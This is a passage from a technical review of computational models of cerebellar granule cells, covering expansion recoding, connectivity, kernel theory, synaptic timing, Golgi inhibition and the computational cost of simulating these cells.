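In the simpler of their two models, there is no noise and every terminal is either on or off. Each granule cell receives input from a fixed number of randomly chosen terminals, gives them equal weight, and fires if enough of them are active. Billings and colleagues considered a billion random input patterns, roughly the number of 30-millisecond moments in the one-year life of a small wild rodent. Telling a billion patterns apart takes 29.9 bits of information. They looked for the networks that kept more than 99% of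 this information, while being less active than their inputs, over the widest range of mossy fibre activity.

A short calculation shows that these two aims conflict. Suppose 30% of the terminals are active and a granule cell fires when at least three-quarters of its inputs are active.

| Inputs per cell | Active inputs needed | Granule cells active | Average number active out of 509 |
|---|---|---|---|
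| 1 | 1 | 30% | 153 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7% | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.4% | 43 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.004% | 0.02 |

With one input per cell, the layer is a relay that keeps all the information but doesn't reduce activity. With 20 inputs, about 98% of patterns excite no granule cell, so a Purkinje cell could not tell them apart. This happens because the share of active terminals varies less between large samples than between small ones. In a random sample of 20 terminals, the active share stays close to 30% and almost never reaches 75%, whereas in a sample of four it often reaches 75%. If 80% of the terminals are active, the 20-input network passes on the information, but about 80% of the granule cells also fire, so the code is no sparser than the input.

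With the threshold fixed at three-quarters of the inputs, networks with two or three inputs per cell did best. The best number rose when Billings and colleagues made the threshold increase with mossy fibre activity, an adjustment that Marr and Albus had proposed Golgi cells make. If the threshold reached its maximum when half of the terminals were active, networks with few inputs still did best, and four worked particularly well. Networks with more than five inputs lost information at intermediate levels of activity. When the threshold rose more gently, networks kept nearly all the information whatever the number of inputs, but about half of the granule cells were active.

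To check these results, the group built a more realistic model of the same ball of tissue. Its cells were *integrate-and-fire* units, which add up current from their synapses, leak some of it, and fire when their voltage reaches a threshold. The synapses had measured strengths and became weaker or stronger over a train of spikes, and every cell received constant inhibition. Active mossy fibres fired irregularly at 80 spikes a second and inactive ones at 10. A decoder then had to use the granule cell spikes from a single 30-millisecond window to identify which of 1,024 patterns had been present. Networks with two to seven inputs per cell gave the best compromise, and again four did particularly well. The results changed little when groups of five neighbouring terminals were active together.

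This agreement is evidence about how much detail a model of the layer needs. The on-off cells predicted which wiring would work best even though they had no voltage, changing synapses or spikes. It is less clear that four is the best number, since anything from two to seven inputs per cell did well in the realistic model. The comparison also weights every level of mossy fibre activity equally. If mossy fibres in some region stayed within a narrow range of activity, a different number of inputs might suit that region better.

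### How shared inputs make cells respond alike

Cells with more inputs also have more inputs in common. Suppose each granule cell connects at random to *k* of the same *N* terminals. Two cells then share *k*²/*N* terminals on average, or a fraction *k*/*N* of each cell's inputs. If the terminals vary independently, the average correlation between the two cells' summed inputs is also *k*/*N*. With 176 terminals, this correlation is 2% for four inputs and 9% for 16. If every cell contacted every terminal with equal weight and had the same threshold, all the cells would give the same output, and the layer would carry no more information than one cell.

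Real mossy fibres add further correlations, because neighbouring terminals often carry related signals. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation in feedforward networks* (Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver, 2017) tested how a granule cell layer processes such input. The study modelled a similar ball of tissue, with about 180 terminals and 480 granule cells, and made nearby terminals more likely to be active together. The granule cells gave no output below a threshold of three-quarters of the maximum input, and a steadily increasing output above it.

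To measure pattern separation, the group trained a perceptron to sort 640 patterns into ten arbitrary classes, and counted how many passes through the patterns it needed to reach a set level of error. The perceptron took its input either from the granule cells or directly from the mossy fibres. With two to five inputs per granule cell, it learned up to eight times faster from the granule cells than from the mossy fibres. With 16 inputs per cell, it learned more slowly from the granule cells than from the mossy fibres.

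Sparse activity could not explain this difference. Networks with four and with 16 inputs per cell reduced activity by similar amounts on average. Stronger correlations among the mossy fibres increased the benefit of the four-input layer, even though they made its activity less sparse relative to the input. The total variance of the granule cells, which measures how widely their activity patterns spread, followed learning speed more closely, but it overestimated the performance of densely wired networks.

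The missing factor was correlation across the whole population. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues measured it from the lengths of the main axes of the cloud of activity patterns, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. They divided the longest length by the sum of all the lengths, then rescaled the result to run from 0 for a perfectly round cloud to 1 for a straight line. Dense wiring gave high values, but in networks with few inputs per cell, the granule cells often had a lower value than the mossy fibres that drove them.

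The threshold lowers the correlation because many of the fluctuations that two cells share are too small to reach it and so never appear in their output. When the group removed the threshold, the granule cells were always more correlated than the mossy fibres. With many inputs per cell, the threshold was not enough because the cells' summed inputs were too similar, so sparse wiring is also necessary.

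A shuffling test confirmed that correlation was the cause. The group repeatedly picked one granule cell and swapped its responses to two randomly chosen patterns, until the granule cells were exactly as correlated as the mossy fibres. Each swap changed how the cell's activity related to that of other cells, but not the cell's own average activity or variance. With the shuffled patterns, the perceptron learned quickly whatever the number of inputs per cell. Learning with the original correlations was up to 20 times slower than this in densely wired networks, and up to four times faster in sparsely wired ones.

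Very sparse activity also slowed learning in this model. Raising the threshold reduced correlation further, but it left too little variation among the granule cells. The layer could speed up learning with either sparse or fairly dense activity, and did not need the levels below 5% that Marr and Albus had expected. An integrate-and-fire version gave the same overall result, with learning up to four times faster than learning directly from the mossy fibres.

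Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, calculated how the dimensionality of the expanded layer depends on the number of inputs per cell. If the total number of synapses is fixed, doubling the inputs per cell halves the number of cells, and extra inputs also make the cells more alike. As Brunel and colleagues recount, for realistic numbers of mossy fibres and granule cells, four or five inputs bring the dimensionality close to its maximum and give each granule cell a unique set of inputs. The theory also covers the Kenyon cells of the fruit fly, which recode smells much as granule cells recode mossy fibre signals. It predicts that their dimensionality peaks near the number of inputs they actually have, about seven.

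Granule cells need very few inputs each for almost all of them to have a unique combination. If Marr's 200,000 granule cells were connected at random to his 7,000 mossy fibres, about 800 pairs of cells would share the same inputs with two inputs per cell, and almost certainly none would with four. In a population that large, 800 duplicate pairs would hardly matter, so the case for four inputs depends more on dimensionality than on uniqueness.

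The result also depends on the input synapses being fixed. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues let an error signal train the synapses onto the expanded layer, dense wiring worked better, because training can give each cell a useful combination of inputs that chance would not. The small number of inputs on real granule cells is therefore weak evidence that no detailed error signal trains those inputs. The evidence is weak because lack of space might also limit the number of dendrites, and because synapses can change without an error signal.

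### Many fixed units and a linear reader

Machine learning offers a general explanation of how simple units can support complex learning. In the perceptron theory, the Purkinje cell is a *linear reader*, meaning that it responds to a weighted sum of granule cell activity. Training changes the weights by adding or subtracting the granule cell patterns that the training examples evoke. After training, the response to a new input is therefore a sum over the training examples, where each example contributes a coefficient times the overlap between its granule cell pattern and the pattern for the new input.

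If *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the activity of granule cell *i* for input *x*, the overlap for two inputs *x* and *x*′ is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = [*h*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*′) + … + *h*_M(*x*)*h*_M(*x*′)] / *M*

This function, called the *kernel* of the layer, determines how far learning about one input carries over to another. In Marr's overlap formula, for example, the kernel for granule cells that need all four of their inputs is approximately proportional to (*W*/*L*)⁴, where *W*/*L* is the similarity of the two mossy fibre patterns.

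With a suitable kernel, a linear reader can learn very complicated functions even though everything before it stays fixed. The complexity comes from the number and variety of the units. If the units are wired at random, a larger layer also makes the kernel more reliable, because chance deviations shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of cells. *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding* (2026) applies this idea to the human cerebellum by treating the granule cells as a very large dictionary of random, fixed features. This avoids the need for *backpropagation*, the standard method for training the inner layers of an artificial network, which the brain may not be able to carry out.

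Bae, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellum as a kernel machine*, propose a different version, in which each granule cell responds most strongly to one mossy fibre pattern and progressively less to patterns further from it. With enough such cells, a linear readout can approximate any continuous function. The group tested several ways of choosing the preferred patterns against a random projection, on a task of sorting points into two classes. Networks with 5, 20 or 100 cells usually did better with chosen patterns than with the random projection. The most dependable method was to add a cell whenever an unfamiliar pattern appeared and prune cells from time to time. The random projection came a close second when networks had only five cells and half of the input was irrelevant.

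This proposal requires the cell to do more than Marr's theory does. A threshold unit with excitatory inputs never responds less when another input becomes active, so it cannot respond more to an intermediate level of input than to a high one. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer of ordinary units cannot produce their tuning, and suggest modelling the granule cell layer as several layers. Their simulations also had at most 100 cells, whereas a Purkinje cell has inputs from a hundred thousand or more granule cells, and choosing patterns carefully matters most when there are few cells. The comparison therefore shows that tuned cells can be more efficient, but gives little reason to think that the cerebellum needs them.

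### Smooth functions favour denser activity

High dimensionality helps a reader tell apart many unrelated patterns, but it has a drawback when the inputs are noisy. Brunel and colleagues describe a finding by Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) that sparse activity amplifies the differences between repeated presentations of the same input. For a random expansion, they calculated that the best *coding level*, the fraction of cells active at once, is on the order of one over the square root of the number of cells. For 200,000 cells, this is about 0.2%.

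Many other cerebellar tasks require a network to learn a function that changes gradually with its inputs. To predict where a hand will be in a fifth of a second, for example, it must learn how that position depends on the arm's current position, speed and forces. Similar inputs need similar outputs, and strong pattern separation prevents the network from applying what it learned about one input to similar ones.

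Xie and colleagues compared the two kinds of task in one model. For categorisation, 10,000 threshold-linear cells received random inputs that varied along 50 dimensions, and a linear reader learned to assign 1,000 of these inputs to two arbitrary classes. The best coding level was below 10%, and it stayed there when they changed the number of patterns, the noise or the number of dimensions. For smooth functions, 200,000 cells received inputs that depended on three variables, and the reader learned from 30 examples. The best coding level was higher for functions that changed more slowly, especially when there were few examples to learn from.

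The kernel explains the difference. Any function of the inputs is a sum of components that vary at different rates, much as a sound is a sum of low and high notes. If *c*ⱼ is the size of component *j* in the function to be learned, and λⱼ is the weight of that component in the kernel, the expected error on new inputs is

error = *C*₁ × the sum over all *j* of [*c*ⱼ / (*C*₂ + λⱼ)]²

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the same for every component. A component with a large λ adds little error. If *C*₂ is 0.1, for example, a component with a λ of 0.9 adds only one twenty-fifth as much error as an equally large component with a λ of 0.1. Dense activity shifts the kernel's weight toward slowly varying components and sparse activity shifts it toward rapidly varying ones. A dense code can therefore be the better one for a smooth task despite having a lower dimensionality.

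Models of particular behaviours followed this pattern. The best coding level was much higher for predicting the movement of a two-jointed arm than for learning arbitrary categories. In a model of smell learning in the fruit fly, it was below 10%, consistent with recordings in which 5–10% of Kenyon cells respond to a smell. A wide range of levels worked well for the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

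The best number of inputs per cell depended much less on the task. When Xie and colleagues held the total number of synapses constant, a small number of inputs per cell was best for every smooth function they tried. In another comparison, 200,000 granule cells with four excitatory inputs each, drawn from 7,000 mossy fibres, performed almost as well as cells connected to every mossy fibre with a full range of positive and negative weights. This suggests that, in this model, a cell gains almost nothing from having thousands of adjustable inputs.

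This last result holds only if each mossy fibre carries a mixture of the variables that matter for the task. When Xie and colleagues let each fibre carry only one variable, the layer performed far worse, and adding more fibres didn't help, because the cells had too few ways to differ. With three variables, for example, if all fibres for one variable carry the same signal with equal weight, cells with four inputs can differ only in how many inputs come from each variable. There are just 15 such combinations, so 200,000 cells would include at most 15 distinct kinds.

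Xie and colleagues' results make the theory of simple granule cells compatible with more observations. Dense activity during smooth movement would count against Marr's and Albus's specific predictions, but it would not show that the cells do more than add their inputs and apply a threshold. The theory also becomes harder to test, because almost any coding level might suit some task. Xie and colleagues do make one testable prediction, that artificially reducing granule cell activity should impair smooth motor control.

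### Compression before expansion

If granule cells need mixed inputs, the neurons that supply the mossy fibres have to provide the mixture. *Optimal routing to cerebellum-like structures* (Muscinelli, Wagner and Litwin-Kumar, 2023) extended the theory to this earlier stage, where many signals pass through a much smaller group of neurons on their way to the granule cells. In mammals, this group includes the pontine nuclei. An earlier conference abstract, *Optimal information routing to cerebellum-like structures* (Muscinelli, Xie and colleagues, 2022), describes these groups as anatomical bottlenecks. The 2023 paper concludes that an efficient circuit first compresses its input in a structured way and then expands it at random.

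The dimensionality formula shows why the compression should have structure. If the input contains two independent signals with variances of 9 and 1, its dimensionality is 10²/(9² + 1²), or about 1.22, and randomly wired granule cells would respond mostly to the stronger signal. If the earlier stage rescales the signals to equal strength, the dimensionality is 2 and granule cells can respond to combinations of both. The earlier stage can also discard signals that don't matter for the task. Bae and colleagues note that the cerebellar nuclei send axons back to the pontine nuclei, and that this feedback could train the pontine neurons to keep the relevant signals.

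Muscinelli and colleagues also argue that their theory reconciles correlated granule cell activity with non-linear mixing, since a layer can mix its inputs thoroughly and its cells' activity can still be correlated if those inputs vary in only a few ways. Where learning happens matters more for estimating how much computation a granule cell needs. If pontine neurons select and balance the signals, and Purkinje cells learn what to do with them, the granule cells between them can keep fixed, random connections. A simulation of the brain would still have to include the earlier learning, but this would add to the computation for pontine neurons, and there are far fewer of those than granule cells.

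### What four inputs allow a single cell to do

Apart from the tuned cells of Bae and colleagues, the models above are built from simple granule cells and vary the number of inputs, the threshold and the level of activity. None compares simple granule cells with elaborate ones. The models show that simple units are enough for a layer that separates patterns and speeds up learning, but they don't show whether real granule cells are simple. Tyrrell and Willshaw's simulation has the same limitation.

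The small number of inputs, however, limits how complicated a granule cell could be. Four inputs that are each on or off have only 16 possible states. If the cell's response depends only on the present state, a table with 16 entries reproduces it exactly, whatever happens inside the cell. If the response is also on or off, there are 65,536 such tables, and a single threshold unit with suitable weights, some of them negative, can reproduce 1,882 of them. Even a granule cell that a threshold unit can't reproduce would therefore take little computation to simulate. A table for a Purkinje cell would be impossibly large, because it would need a separate entry for every combination of the cell's hundred thousand or more inputs.

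A granule cell can need much more computation than a point neuron only if its response depends on something that this kind of table leaves out, such as the exact firing rates of its inputs, the timing of their spikes, the cell's own recent activity or changes in its synapses. The models here include little of this. Billings and colleagues count the spikes in a single 30-millisecond window, and Xie and colleagues assume that any changes over time in granule cell activity come mainly from the mossy fibres.

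## The case that granule cells also process time and learn

A threshold unit with fixed weights gives the same response to the same four inputs, whatever happened a tenth of a second earlier. Egidio D'Angelo, a physiologist at the University of Pavia, thinks real granule cells do much more. In *Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum*, D'Angelo accepts that the granule cell layer spreads mossy fibre signals over many cells and makes the signals less alike, but objects that Marr left out time. Mossy fibres carry some signals as short bursts, for example after a touch, and others as long discharges whose rate follows a movement. D'Angelo cites a 2010 analysis in which the timing of the first spike carried at least half of the information passing from mossy fibres to granule cells, and one to three further spikes carried the rest. A model that only counts spikes in a 30-millisecond window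 loses much of this information.

Eyeblink conditioning provides a more direct argument. Barri, Wiechert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Synaptic basis of a sub-second representation of time* that animals can learn a well-timed blink even when experimenters replace the tone with constant stimulation of the mossy fibres. A layer of threshold units with fixed weights would respond to this stimulation with an unchanging pattern, so some part of the circuit must turn the constant input into a changing signal. The granule cell's input synapses and the inhibition around them are two candidates.

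### Synapses that weaken at different speeds

A mossy fibre terminal stores its transmitter in small packets called *vesicles*. Each spike releases some of the vesicles that are ready, and the terminal needs time to replace them. When a fibre starts to fire faster, the first spikes draw on a large stock and cause a large current in the granule cell. The stock then shrinks, and the current falls until the terminal replaces vesicles as fast as it releases them. This fall in current is called *short-term depression*. At some synapses, a spike also makes release more likely for the next few hundredths of a second, an effect called *facilitation*.

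David DiGregorio's group at the Institut Pasteur reported in 2015 that mossy fibres from different sources differ in these properties. In slices from the mouse's vestibular cerebellum, a region that deals with balance and eye movements, they stimulated single mossy fibres and recorded the currents in single granule cells. Some fibres came directly from the balance organs, some came from the vestibular nuclei in the brainstem, and some carried visual signals. Synapses from each source had a characteristic strength and pattern of weakening or strengthening during a train of spikes.

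Most of the granule cells received input from more than one source. When two sources were active together, the cell fired more, and the delay before its first spike depended on the pair. Two input patterns can therefore excite the same granule cell but make it fire at different times. In the group's simulations, a code based on these delays separated very similar patterns better than a threshold did.

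The group sorted 259 connections into five types. It chose the number five by eye, as the point beyond which further types explained little more of the variation, so the types may be convenient divisions of a continuous range. Barri and colleagues, who also belong to DiGregorio's group, used them to build a model of timing. Most of the model's synapses have two stocks of vesicles, one that refills in about 20 milliseconds and one that takes about two seconds. After a mossy fibre switches to a new firing rate, the current from the slow stock approaches its new level with a time constant of

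τ = *T* / (1 + *T*(1 − *r*)*pm*)

Here *T* is the refilling time, *r* is the probability that a release site refills immediately, *p* is the probability that a spike releases a given vesicle, and *m* is the new firing rate. The formula ignores facilitation. The table applies it to the model's values, with *T* = 2 seconds and *r* = 0.6.

| Synapse type | Share of synapses | Release probability, slow stock | Average mossy fibre rate | Time constant, slow stock |
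|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.9 | 200 per second | 14 ms |
| 2 | 16% | 0.8 | 200 per second | 16 ms |
| 3 | 38% | 0.4 | 20 per second | 270 ms |
| 4 | 24% | no slow stock | 20 per second | – |
| 5 | 16% | 0.4 | 20 per second | 270 ms |

Firing rates vary around these averages, which widens the range of time constants further. A type 3 synapse whose fibre fires only five times a second has a time constant of about 770 milliseconds.

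Suppose a type 3 fibre doubles its firing rate from 10 to 20 spikes a second. The current from the slow stock doubles at once, because twice as many spikes draw on the same stock. It then decays over several hundred milliseconds to only 14% above its original level. The synapse therefore mainly transmits changes in its input, and the size of the brief extra current depends more on the relative change in rate than on the absolute change.

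In a simplified version of the model, a granule cell adds eight such currents, two from each of its four inputs, and responds to the part of the sum that exceeds its threshold. The response is brief if the largest relative changes occur in the cell's high-rate, high-release inputs, and long if they occur in its low-rate, low-release inputs. The responses of cells with different sets of inputs therefore have different time courses, even though all the cells follow the same rule.

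Barri and colleagues tested whether this variety is enough for eyeblink conditioning. Their full model had 100 mossy fibres, 3,000 granule cells and one Purkinje cell. They modelled the tone as a sudden switch of all the mossy fibres to new, constant firing rates. Most granule cells peaked within 50 milliseconds and then declined at different speeds, with some taking as long as 700 milliseconds to fall to a tenth of their peak. The Purkinje cell learned to pause at every delay they tried, from 25 to 700 milliseconds, by adjusting only the weights of its inputs from granule cells. When they removed the short-term changes at the synapses, the Purkinje cell did not learn to pause.

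At longer delays, most of the granule cells had settled, so the pauses became shallower and wider, much like those recorded from real Purkinje cells. Learning improved when the fibres with high firing rates had the synapses with high release probabilities, because this pairing widens the range of time constants. Recordings from vestibular fibres show the same pairing.

The model leaves out every other source of timing, so it shows that these synapses could be enough for timing but not that the cerebellum depends on them. Its measurements come from the vestibular region, and Barri and colleagues do not know whether the mechanism could support much longer intervals. They propose testing it directly by driving mossy fibres at constant rates and recording from many granule cells, whose responses should decay faster at higher rates. Recording from many granule cells at this speed is difficult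 because they are so small.

Other parts of the circuit could also supply the timing. Mossy fibre signals often change over time by themselves, and in some regions *unipolar brush cells*, excitatory cells within the granule cell layer, may delay or prolong them. There are also behaviours that rely on the cerebellum but do not seem to need accurate timing, as Diedrichsen and McDougle note.

### From eye position to eye velocity

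In *Neural circuit mechanisms to transform cerebellar population dynamics for motor control*, Herzfeld and Lisberger (2025) looked for where signals change their time course in a working cerebellum. They used electrodes to record from the floccular complex, a region that helps control smooth eye movements, in monkeys. The monkeys followed a moving spot with their eyes for 650 milliseconds and then kept looking at where it stopped.

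The 86 mossy fibres carried information about both the position and the velocity of the eyes, and their activity differed from its resting level while the eyes were held off-centre. The activity of the 101 Purkinje cells mainly followed velocity, peaking about 200 milliseconds after the spot began to move and returning to near its resting level once the eyes stopped. The circuit had removed most of the position signal somewhere between the mossy fibres and the Purkinje cells.

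Herzfeld and Lisberger then ruled out the other cell types. Golgi cells could have subtracted the position signal, but the average rate of the 186 in the sample changed by only 0.6 spikes a second. Unipolar brush cells followed position even more closely than mossy fibres did. Inhibitory cells of the molecular layer already followed velocity, which suggests that the position component is removed before the signal reaches them. That left the granule cells, which the electrodes could not record.

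A depressing synapse would do roughly what this argument requires. While the eyes are held off-centre, the mossy fibre keeps firing at its new rate, but most of the extra current it causes would fade. Herzfeld and Lisberger themselves mention short-term changes at this synapse as a possible mechanism. But the change could also happen one step later, at the synapses that parallel fibres make on Purkinje cells and molecular layer cells, if both kinds of synapse filter their input in the same way. Recordings from granule cells would show which of these is right.

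A model with 1,000 granule units was built to test whether granule cells could supply the missing step. Each unit had four randomly chosen mossy fibre inputs and its own temporal filter. With fitted weights, the model accounted for an average of 94% of the variance in the firing of individual Purkinje cells. This shows that the proposed filters are sufficient to reproduce the firing closely. It is weaker evidence that real granule cells have them, because the weights were fitted to the data and other models of granule cell responses also reproduced the recordings, though less well.

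Granule cells also behave differently in the two models. Herzfeld and Lisberger's units peak one after another throughout the movement, while most of Barri and colleagues' cells peak almost immediately and decline at different rates. When Barri and colleagues added a single Golgi cell to their model, more granule cells fired late, so inhibition could account for part of the difference.

### Golgi inhibition as a control of threshold, gain and timing

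In Marr's and Albus's models, Golgi cells regulate how many granule cells fire. Inhibition can reduce a granule cell's firing by raising its threshold or by lowering its gain. Suppose a cell fires at a rate of *g*(*I* − θ) whenever its input *I* exceeds its threshold θ, where *g* is its *gain*. With *g* = 10 and θ = 3, inputs of 4 and 6 give 10 and 30 spikes a second. Raising the threshold to 4 gives 0 and 20, so the weaker input no longer makes the cell fire. Halving the gain instead gives 5 and 15, so both inputs still do. Only the higher threshold makes the code sparser, because a lower gain reduces firing rates without changing which cells are active.

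Golgi inhibition has a *tonic* part, which is always present, and a *phasic* part, which follows individual bursts of Golgi cell activity. According to D'Angelo, Mitchell and Silver showed in 2003 that tonic inhibition regulates the gain of granule cells, and many took this as support for Marr. But D'Angelo argues that this work left out the phasic part, which is several times more powerful and affects when granule cells fire as well as how much.

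A burst of spikes in the mossy fibres excites granule cells and Golgi cells together. Inhibition from the Golgi cells reaches the granule cells slightly later and cuts their response short, so a granule cell has only a brief window to fire. The inhibition also spreads sideways. In slices, a burst produces a central spot about 50 micrometres in radius where excitation dominates, surrounded by a ring where inhibition dominates. Inhibition and slow receptors at the excitatory synapses together make the layer transmit bursts above 50 spikes a second better than slower ones. D'Angelo therefore describes the layer as a set of filters in space and time.

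Receptors outside synapses can produce phasic as well as tonic inhibition. Gilbert and Miall (2021), in *How and Why the Cerebellum Recodes Input Signals*, cite an estimate that 98% of the inhibition of granule cells acts through these receptors, but part of this inhibition rises within a few milliseconds. The high percentage is therefore not evidence that inhibition is nearly constant.

Some network models use Golgi cells to generate timing. In *A spiking network model for passage-of-time representation in the cerebellum*, Yamazaki and Tanaka (2007) connected granule and Golgi cells at random in a loop and made the cells integrate their inputs slowly. A constant tone then activated different groups of granule cells in a non-repeating sequence, so the group active at any moment showed how long the tone had lasted. The model produces this timing without synaptic depression at the mossy fibre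 synapse.

In a larger, three-dimensional model, Sudhakar, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Spatiotemporal network coding of physiological mossy fiber inputs*, found that Golgi cells fired in a shared rhythm along the direction of the parallel fibres and confined granule cell firing to the gaps between their own bursts. When mossy fibres in a small patch increased their rate from 10 to 80 spikes a second, about ten times as many granule cells there fired in any given millisecond, so the inhibition did not hold the number of active cells constant in the way Albus had proposed.

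The monkey recordings fit these models poorly. The Golgi cells fired steadily and only a quarter of them responded detectably to the eye movements, so Golgi inhibition in that task seems to be nearly tonic, as in the simpler view. But much of D'Angelo's evidence comes from sudden bursts, such as those after a touch, and smooth eye movements may never produce the strong, synchronous input that phasic inhibition needs.

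### Long-term change at the mossy fibre synapse

Short-term depression disappears within seconds, but the same synapses can also strengthen or weaken for much longer, contrary to Marr's assumption that their weights are fixed. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for these longer-lasting changes in the cerebellum and in the insect mushroom body, whose Kenyon cells recode smells.

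A small rise in calcium entering the granule cell has no lasting effect on the synapse, a moderate rise weakens it and a large rise strengthens it. Calcium rises most when the mossy fibre is active while the granule cell is already excited, so inputs that arrive together with others are more likely to be strengthened. In slices, repeatedly pairing mossy fibre and granule cell spikes within about 25 milliseconds of each other strengthens the synapse if the mossy fibre fires first and weakens it if the granule cell does.

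Inhibition can make synapses weaken instead of strengthen, because it limits how excited the granule cell becomes. In anaesthetised rats and mice, touching the face or whiskers normally weakens the synapses, but strengthens them when a drug blocks the main receptors for inhibition. In cerebellar slices, synapses strengthen at the centre of an active spot and weaken in the inhibited ring around it. Nicotine, which mimics a chemical signal linked to attention, can also turn weakening into strengthening.

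Most of the change occurs on the mossy fibre's side of the synapse, where the release probability rises or falls. This links long-term learning to timing, because Barri and colleagues' formula includes release probability. If learning raised the release probability of a type 3 synapse from 0.4 to 0.6, the first spike after a rest would cause 50% more current from the slow stock. But the stock would also empty faster, so the steady current at 20 spikes a second would rise by only about 5%, and the time constant would fall from 270 to about 190 milliseconds. Such strengthening mostly affects how promptly the granule cell responds. In *Spike Timing Regulation on the Millisecond Scale by Distributed Synaptic Plasticity*, Garrido, Ros and D'Angelo (2013) found a similar effect in a simulated network, where the strength of the mossy fibre synapses set the delay before a granule cell's first spike.

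Rudelt and colleagues conclude that expansion layers learn a *representation* rather than encoding inputs in a fixed way. In their view, the layer adjusts which inputs its cells respond to, and how strongly, so that the next stage has better patterns to learn from. Strong and relevant inputs gain influence while weak ones lose it, and inhibition may keep neighbouring cells from learning the same thing. Marr's argument for fixed input weights does not apply to this kind of learning, because these synapses can also weaken.

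The evidence that such learning serves behaviour is stronger in insects. After fruit flies form a long-term memory of a rewarded smell, more input terminals in the mushroom body respond to that smell. Honey bees and leaf-cutting ants show structural changes in the same region after similar training. Rudelt and colleagues describe much less work on signals of relevance in the cerebellum, and that work relies mainly on nicotine. They also say no current theory explains well how learning from mere exposure and learning from reward work together in these layers.

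The granule cell layer could learn its representation and still perform expansion recoding. Its synapses could adjust slowly to the statistics of their inputs while Purkinje cells do most of the learning about particular movements. But the granule cell patterns would then gradually shift, which could make what Purkinje cells had learned from the old patterns less accurate.

### Recoding as normalisation

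Gilbert and Miall also reject the standard account, but in their alternative the granule cell does less. They propose that the granule cell layer exists mainly to discard information. Mossy fibres carry many kinds of signals, with very different rates and patterns, to a circuit that looks nearly the same everywhere. In their hypothesis, the layer converts them all into one standard format, so the rest of the circuit does not have to specialise.

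A granule cell in this scheme needs about three active inputs, and each of its dendrites is the site of a separate contest. Either the mossy fibre outcompetes the Golgi inhibition there or the inhibition vetoes it. If a fraction *a* of the local mossy fibres is active and the probability of a veto is *v*, each dendrite delivers an effective input with probability *q* = *a*(1 − *v*). For a cell with four dendrites and a threshold of three, the probability of firing is

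4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴

Gilbert and Miall apply this to a small region with 8,750 granule cells and 100 mossy fibres. With 30 fibres active and no vetoes, about 730 granule cells would fire. With the same 30 fibres active and a veto probability of one half, about 105 would fire, the same as with 15 active fibres and no vetoes. Golgi cells can therefore hold the number of active granule cells within a narrow range by adjusting a single probability, and the parallel fibres give them the feedback they need to do so. Gilbert and Miall stress that this regulates the number of active cells, not their gain.

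Purkinje cells then use the pattern of active granule cells as a learned cue for when to respond. The firing rates of the whole group determine how strong the response is, regardless of which cell fires at which rate. Learning pushes parallel fibre synapses towards fully on or fully off, so the circuit doesn't need finely graded weights or an algorithm to train them.

This is still a hypothesis, which Gilbert and Miall support with anatomy, published physiology and simulation. The large share of silent parallel fibre synapses fits their on-or-off scheme, but a perceptron at full capacity would also have silent synapses. Experiments would count against their theory if they showed that Purkinje cells depend on finely graded weights, or that changing the rates of particular granule cells alters the response while the group's overall rates stay the same. If the theory is right, a granule cell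 only needs to count its inputs and pass on their approximate rate. A simulation might not have to track each cell's rate, since only the group's rates would affect the Purkinje cell.

### How much these mechanisms would add to a model

Each mechanism adds *state variables*, numbers the model must store and update from one time step to the next. The threshold unit has none. The table gives approximate counts for a granule cell with four inputs. The first three rows follow published models, and the others are based on an assumed simple model of each process.

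| Mechanism | Extra variables | Total per granule cell |
|---|---|---|
| Vesicle depletion only | 2 per synapse | 8 |
| Depletion, facilitation and loss of receptor sensitivity | up to 5 per synapse | up to 20 |
| Herzfeld and Lisberger's temporal filter | 2 per cell | 2 |
| Long-term change | 2 per synapse (strength and calcium) | 8 |
| Tonic Golgi inhibition | 1 for a whole neighbourhood | almost 0 |
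| Phasic Golgi inhibition | 1 or 2 per dendrite | 4 to 8 |

The temporal filter is an alternative to detailed synapses, so a model would not need both. Barri and colleagues also give each granule cell one variable for its firing rate, which follows its input with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. A model with all the detailed mechanisms would then have up to 37 variables per cell.

A granule cell with these features could still count as a simple unit, because it has only four synapses and so needs little computation. Updating one variable takes roughly two to six additions and multiplications. By a rough count, a point neuron with four inputs needs 9 operations per time step. A granule cell needs about 60 with Barri and colleagues' simplified synapses (about 7 times as many), about 145 with their full synapses (about 16 times), and about 200 with long-term change and phasic inhibition added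 (about 22 times). A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 2,000 operations, so even the most detailed of these granule cell models would take only about a tenth as much computation.

Barri and colleagues' model also keeps the rule inside the granule cell, which still adds its inputs and applies a threshold. The timing comes from what happens to each input before the cell adds them. D'Angelo would add the cell's ion channels and firing patterns, which these counts leave out.

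Some of the variables can be shared between granule cells. In Barri and colleagues' full model, every synapse of a given mossy fibre has the same properties, and its variables depend only on that fibre's firing rate. The model's 100 fibres therefore need at most 500 variables, compared with up to 60,000 if each of the 12,000 synapses had its own. The variables for phasic inhibition could be shared in a similar way if the dendrites around one mossy fibre terminal, perhaps 50 of them, receive nearly the same inhibition. Long-term change limits this sharing because it depends on each granule cell's activity, so two synapses of the same fibre can develop different release probabilities.

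## How simple a model reproduces a granule cell's electrical behaviour

A point neuron has a single voltage, but a real granule cell receives its excitatory inputs at the ends of its dendrites and starts its spikes in the axon. One voltage describes the cell well only if these places have nearly the same voltage. Physiologists call such a cell *electrotonically compact*. Modellers divide cells that are not compact into *compartments*, each with its own voltage, and calculate the current between neighbouring compartments.

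Each type of ion channel opens and closes at its own speed, so it adds variables to a model, but all of these variables can belong to one compartment.

### How evenly voltage spreads through the cell

Current that enters a dendrite can flow along its core or leak out through its membrane. The *length constant*, λ, is the distance over which a steady voltage would fall to 37% of its starting value in a very long dendrite:

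λ = √(*R*ₘ*d* / 4*R*ᵢ)

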